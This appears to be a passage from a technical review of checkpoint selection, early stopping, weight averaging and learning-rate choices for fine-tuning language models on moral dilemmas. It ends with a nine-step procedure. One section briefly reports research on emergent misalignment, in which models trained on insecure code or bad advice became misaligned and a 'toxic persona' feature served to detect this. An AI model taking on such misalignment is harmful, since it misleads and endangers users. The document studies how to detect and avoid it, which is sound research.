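An and Du's utilitarian model did best at the last step. A strict stopping rule could have ended training at a temporary dip, before the model reached that checkpoint.

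### Choosing after a run and stopping during it

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested the two options on the same training runs. They trained small networks on 26 tables of data and a larger network on two image collections, recording validation and test scores after every pass. For each run, they worked out which checkpoint a rule would have kept and how far that checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the run. Their stopping rule ended training after 20 passes in a row without a new best validation score.

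The table shows the shortfall that only the worst 5% of runs exceeded, for networks trained on the tabular datasets with the usual cross-entropy loss. The target was macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight.

| Validation score used | Choosing after the full run | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

Apicella and colleagues compared four validation scores in this setting, and macro-F1 was the best for choosing a checkpoint but the worst for deciding when to stop. One likely reason is that a score based on counting right answers can stay flat for many passes through the training data while the model is still improving, so the stopping rule ends training too early. Other settings gave different rankings, and the study did not test language models. But the number of right decisions on 50 dilemmas changes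 in even coarser steps than the scores in the study did, so the same problem could easily arise.

### Prechelt's stopping rule

The best-known stopping rule of this kind comes from Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*. It measures how far the current validation error $E(t)$ has risen above the lowest error so far, $E_{\text{opt}}(t)$, as a percentage:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E(t)}{E_{\text{opt}}(t)} - 1\right)$$

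Prechelt calls this the generalisation loss. Training ends when it exceeds a threshold, and the developer keeps the weights that had the lowest validation error. Prechelt tried thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Suppose a developer applies the rule to 50 moral dilemmas and counts a decision as an error when it doesn't match the framework's label. If the model goes from 15 errors to 17, the error rate rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and the generalisation loss is 13, far above every threshold Prechelt tried. Even an increase from 15 errors to 16 would give a loss of 6.7 and end the run.

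At an error rate of 30%, a threshold of 5 would tolerate one extra error only with at least 67 dilemmas, and a threshold of 1 would need at least 334. Ordinary noise could trigger the rule even with that many dilemmas. A model that has stopped changing might have an even chance of an error on six of the 50 dilemmas and always decide the other 44 the same way, getting 12 of those wrong. With a threshold of 5, the rule would end that model's run within the next three evaluations about 87% of the time.

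Prechelt measured squared error, which changes gradually, so a single example mattered less, but one of the validation curves still had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began. Prechelt therefore also tested rules that stop training later, such as after several successive rises in error. In 59% of 1,296 runs, stopping after two rises found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 rules reached, and stopping after eight found it in 76%.

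Across the experiment, slower stopping rules reduced test error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. The extra time matters for a run lasting weeks, but a developer training a small model for 150 steps can probably finish the run and choose a checkpoint afterwards.

### What selection gained in supervised fine-tuning

After a run finishes, choosing a good checkpoint is still a problem. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) reports the most thorough test of checkpoint selection on language models. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters on about 2,700 mathematics or common-sense examples, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps. Their main set has 75 runs and 1,038 checkpoints. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst.

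That spread makes selection look worthwhile, but the developer has to find the good checkpoint with limited validation data. Chang and colleagues compared three ways of doing so:

- **Validation loss:** keep the checkpoint that gives the reference answers the highest probability.
- **Generated accuracy:** have each checkpoint write answers, and keep the one with the most right.
- **Checkpoint agreement:** keep the checkpoint that most often gives the answer most common among all the checkpoints. This needs no answer key.

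In the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.76 points below the last checkpoint on separate test questions (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32 below). Chang and colleagues don't investigate why. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few examples with extreme losses pushed up the average loss while accuracy stayed level or improved.

For 60 of the mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues also varied the number of validation examples. The table gives the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy minus the last checkpoint's, in percentage points:

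| Validation examples | Validation loss | Generated accuracy | Checkpoint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.75 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| 128 | −0.72 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 256 | −0.69 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| 305–313 | −0.70 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

With all the validation examples, selecting checkpoints by generated accuracy scored 0.71 points higher than selecting them by validation loss, and selecting by agreement scored 0.85 points higher. Neither method clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. The confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.33 to +0.35 for generated accuracy and from −0.08 to +0.37 for agreement. Any average gain over the last checkpoint in these runs was probably small, though the intervals don't rule one out.

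Chang and colleagues then trained 12 new common-sense models after fixing their analysis. With 1,024 validation questions, choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy gained 0.09 points over keeping the last one, and choosing by agreement gained 0.12, but both intervals again included zero. With only 32 questions, choosing by generated accuracy did 0.78 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint, so a developer with few validation questions may do better without checkpoint selection.

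Results varied between set-ups in ways the averages don't show. In the mathematics runs, choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy helped in 9 combinations of model and training settings and hurt in 10. A selection rule's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will help with another.

Chang and colleagues also measured same-item optimism, the inflation that comes from choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same examples. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. Its lead over the last checkpoint was 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but only 0.05 on the other half. For checkpoint agreement, the leads were +0.28 and −0.03.

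Most of these halves had about 660 questions. If the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 1.29-point gap would be about 4.7 points on 50 questions, or roughly two dilemmas. This is a rough extrapolation from mathematics, but it agrees with the earlier estimate of how far An and Du's score could seem to fall from its peak by chance.

### When selection pays

Other experiments found large benefits from keeping an early checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, avoided most of the measured misalignment from insecure code that way. Their results don't contradict those of Chang and colleagues, because the size of the decline determines how easy the better checkpoint is to find.

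Consider a choice between an earlier checkpoint and the last one, where the earlier one is truly better by $\Delta$. If the developer keeps whichever scores higher on $n$ validation dilemmas, the average gain over always keeping the last checkpoint is about

$$\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of dilemmas on which the two checkpoints decide differently, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below its argument. If the last checkpoint is the better one, $\Delta$ is negative and so is the gain. With $d = 0.2$, the chance of choosing the better checkpoint is:

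| True difference | 50 dilemmas | 300 dilemmas | 1,000 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% | 65% | 76% |
| 3 points | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 points | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

In Chang and colleagues' main set, the best-scoring checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.97 points on the full test, and part of that gap was luck. They were therefore using about 300 validation examples to detect differences not much larger than those in the first row. The language model trained on the card game lost 8.5 points between its peak and the end of SFT, and one model trained with a science rubric lost 21.5. Declines that large are easy to see even with modest validation sets.

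If the deontological model really lost three or four decisions out of 50, its case lies between these extremes. With a loss of seven points, the developer would choose the better of two checkpoints about 87% of the time, though comparing more than two would make mistakes more likely. If the last checkpoint were three points better, the developer would wrongly keep the earlier one 32% of the time, losing about one point on average across all such choices.

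An and Du used reinforcement learning, while Chang and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed answers. Chang and colleagues also kept lowering the learning rate until the end of training, which may have made their last checkpoints unusually good. Their near-zero gain from checkpoint selection is therefore a reason to compare a chosen checkpoint with the last one, but it doesn't predict how much selection would help in a moral GRPO run.

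### Uncertainty-guided selection in GRPO

The closest test with GRPO is Nguyen and colleagues' study of three models with at most about a billion weights, trained on mathematics. They trained each model for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. Their method scores each checkpoint from the training log, so it needs no validation set:

1. At each step, record the reward and token probabilities of eight sampled answers to each of eight questions.
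2. For each checkpoint, take the questions from the preceding 100 steps.
3. Measure the model's uncertainty on each question as the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of its answers, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token.
4. Keep only the most uncertain questions. When the training data was GSM8K, this was 3%, 8% or 10% of them, depending on the model.
5. Average the rewards on those questions, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

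The idea is that if a model succeeds on the questions it finds hardest, it has probably learned something general. Rewards on easy questions are nearly the same at every checkpoint, so including them would make the checkpoints harder to tell apart.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on three datasets with three seeds each and tested the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks. By their count, the method was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons, while keeping the last checkpoint was best or tied in 7. The size of the gain varied a lot between benchmarks. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and training data, in percentage points relative to the last checkpoint:

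| Test | Uncertainty-guided choice | Choice by validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Minerva Math | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| AMC 2023 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| Average | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Two of these gains need some caution. Nguyen and colleagues used MATH-500 to decide what share of questions to keep, so same-item optimism inflates the gain on that benchmark. AMC 2023 has only about 50 problems, so a gain of 2.8 points is one or two problems per model. On the other two benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points. Choosing the checkpoint by validation reward did slightly worse than keeping the last one, as one might expect from Chang and colleagues' SFT runs.

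The method would be hard to use on An and Du's data. If each step used one dilemma, the most uncertain 10% of the 25 steps before a checkpoint would be only two or three dilemmas. The average token probability also mostly measures how predictable the wording is, not how sure the model is of its decision. Because the score comes from the training reward, it would also rise with the keyword bonus, though a developer could at least compute it from the decision reward alone.

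### Rules that watch a second property

A second measurement can rule out checkpoints that score well but are unusable for another reason. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI used one to select checkpoints of reasoning models trained to give bad advice or write insecure code. Later checkpoints were more misaligned but also more often incoherent. To avoid counting incoherent answers as misaligned, the researchers analysed the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers, and less than 15% by a looser definition of incoherence.

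Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, tracked the standard deviation of rewards while training small language models with PPO. It rose with the average reward at first, then dropped sharply as the model began to repeat a few high-reward sentences. Cha and Cho kept a checkpoint with a high average reward from before that drop, even though the average could still rise afterwards.

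Researchers used both rules for practical reasons. Neither paper compares its rule with keeping the last checkpoint or with choosing by a held-out score, so it isn't clear how much either rule helps.

The reward-variance rule would also need changing for moral dilemmas. With An and Du's decision rewards of +3 and −1, the reward's standard deviation is $4\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a right decision. This falls from 2.0 at $p = 0.5$ to 1.2 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.4 at $p = 0.99$, so a developer who stopped at the drop would be stopping because training had worked. A loss of variety in the written reasoning would be a better warning sign of repetition.

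The coherence rule is easier to adapt. A developer could exclude any checkpoint with more than, say, 2% unreadable decisions, but would have to set the limit before seeing the scores. This would address one possible explanation of the deontological decline, that the answers became harder to parse.

A second measurement can also come from inside the model. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern of internal activity in every misaligned model they examined, which they call a "toxic persona" feature. By measuring it, they could sometimes detect that a training procedure would cause misalignment earlier than they could by testing the model's answers. But this warning is specific to that kind of misalignment. To use the method on a deontological model, a developer would first have to find a feature that tracks deontological reasoning and show that it changes before the model's decisions do.

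### Averaging checkpoints

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer can average the weights of several. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ are the weights of $m$ neighbouring checkpoints, the simplest average is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i$$

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints tends to cancel out small random changes, and the developer doesn't have to decide which checkpoint was best. Averaging takes almost no extra compute because it needs no further training.

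Recent results are mixed and mostly come from pretraining. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that an average of a model's last six checkpoints, weighted towards the later ones, consistently beat each of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 checkpoint averages with one selected checkpoint. A plain average of 13 late checkpoints had the best overall rank, but the selected checkpoint was slightly better in English, at 77.39% accuracy against 77.28%. The developers had selected that checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which may have given it an advantage.

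Averaging can also make a training curve easier to read. *MaP* (2025) reports that merging four to eight checkpoints made most benchmark results considerably steadier. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) also considers combining the answers of several checkpoints instead of their weights, which would mean a majority vote on a two-option dilemma.

Averaging scores across checkpoints can show that an apparent gain depended on which checkpoint was chosen. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one training method led by 2.93 points on a grammar test at step 10,000 but trailed by 0.28 points when scores were averaged over six checkpoints.

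There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges past checkpoints while training a model that acts on images and text, and uses the merged model to teach the current one. This teaching changes the run itself, so the paper doesn't show what averaging checkpoints after a GRPO run would do.

Averaging checkpoints should help if noisy updates made the deontological score fluctuate, but less if the model was steadily getting worse. In that case, an average of steps 75 to 150 would combine the best checkpoint with several worse ones and probably score somewhere in between. A developer could test this by scoring the average on the same dilemmas as the individual checkpoints.

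### Lowering the learning rate

A lower learning rate might prevent the decline rather than just avoid its effects. In the mathematics experiment described in the previous section, which used the same base model as An and Du, halving the rate early enough prevented a collapse. Most other recent evidence concerns SFT and the loss of earlier abilities.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low learning rates in SFT help a model keep its earlier features and abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of performance. The models forgot less English at lower learning rates, but they needed more steps, and each further reduction in the rate helped less.

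Lower learning rates can also leave the new task partly unlearned. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that simply lowering the rate reduced forgetting but didn't reach competitive accuracy on the new task. Its method instead takes small steps on batches with a high loss and larger ones as the model improves. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that a third pass over the data at a low rate added a little, but the model still gained less than it did from two passes at a higher rate.

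*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* shows that most of the lost performance was on tests where a model has to write an answer, such as tests of coding, mathematics and instruction following. Multiple-choice tests could therefore miss much of the damage to a moral-reasoning model.

For a GRPO run on dilemmas, a lower learning rate may only delay the peak. If the score falls once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point, halving the rate could move the peak from step 75 to around step 150, and the run would then seem to improve until the end. To find out whether the lower rate prevents the decline or only delays it, a developer should train the slower run for longer and compare the two runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model as well as at equal steps.

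### A procedure for a small moral dataset

Nobody has tested a complete selection procedure on moral-reasoning models, so the steps below combine results from other tasks with inferences from the statistics of small tests.

1. **Fix the rule before training.** Write down the number of steps, which checkpoints to score, how to break ties and how to treat unreadable answers. *PragReST* (2026), a GRPO study of how models understand implied meaning, does this by applying one fixed selection rule to all runs. Chang and colleagues fixed their common-sense analysis in advance too. The case for doing so is well established in statistics, but neither study measured how much it improved the final model.

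2. **Finish the run and save checkpoints along the way.** Apicella and colleagues' results support this for small networks and image models. Extending it to short GRPO runs is an inference. A developer who must stop early to save money should wait for several bad evaluations, not react to the first.

3. **Choose on validation dilemmas that played no part in training.** *PragReST* generated a fresh set, removed any item that also appeared in the training data, and scored every checkpoint on the same items. Its selection score was the training reward on new examples. A developer with An and Du's reward should leave out the keyword bonus, or the choice may favour models that use more keywords. Chang and colleagues tested the value of more validation examples, but only in SFT and on questions with right answers.

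4. **Use raw decision counts.** Count how often each checkpoint chooses the framework's action, and show the count for each framework beside any alignment score. Present the two options in both orders to expose any preference for option A. Nobody has compared checkpoint selection by raw counts with selection by the softmax score, so this step is an inference.

5. **Keep the last checkpoint unless an earlier one is clearly better.** With 100 validation dilemmas, for example, the rule could require at least five more right decisions. If two equally good checkpoints differ on 20 dilemmas, an earlier one will meet that requirement by chance about 13% of the time. Scoring fewer checkpoints gives luck fewer opportunities. Chang and colleagues' results support the last checkpoint as the default, while the margin of five is an inference.

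6. **Train with several seeds and apply the same rule to each.** Report every result, including runs in which selection made the model worse. If the peaks come at very different steps, the developer should not recommend one stopping point for future runs. Three seeds are common in the studies above, but no study shows that three are enough for moral dilemmas.

7. **Track more than one held-out score.** Besides the main count, use a test of general reasoning, a count of unreadable answers and a second set of moral judgements. One score can improve while another falls, as in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' run. Decide in advance which score chooses the checkpoint and how large a loss on the others would disqualify it. Those limits are a matter of judgement.

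8. **Report on untouched dilemmas from another source.** Open this test set only after choosing. Chang and colleagues' split-half experiment directly supports using different items. Taking them from a different source is an inference from the close resemblance among MoralChoice dilemmas. The new dilemmas also need reliable labels for each framework, preferably checked by people who know the theories. If the chosen checkpoint is right and the last one wrong on 12% of dilemmas, and the reverse holds on 4%, the developer would need about 195 dilemmas for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

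9. **Report the last checkpoint beside the chosen one.** Give both counts on the same test dilemmas, the number of decisions that differ in each direction, and a confidence interval for the difference. Chang and colleagues' experiments support this comparison most directly, because their selection rules beat validation loss without clearly beating the last checkpoint. For An and Du's deontological run, it would mean publishing the step-150 score beside the 0.657 from step 75.
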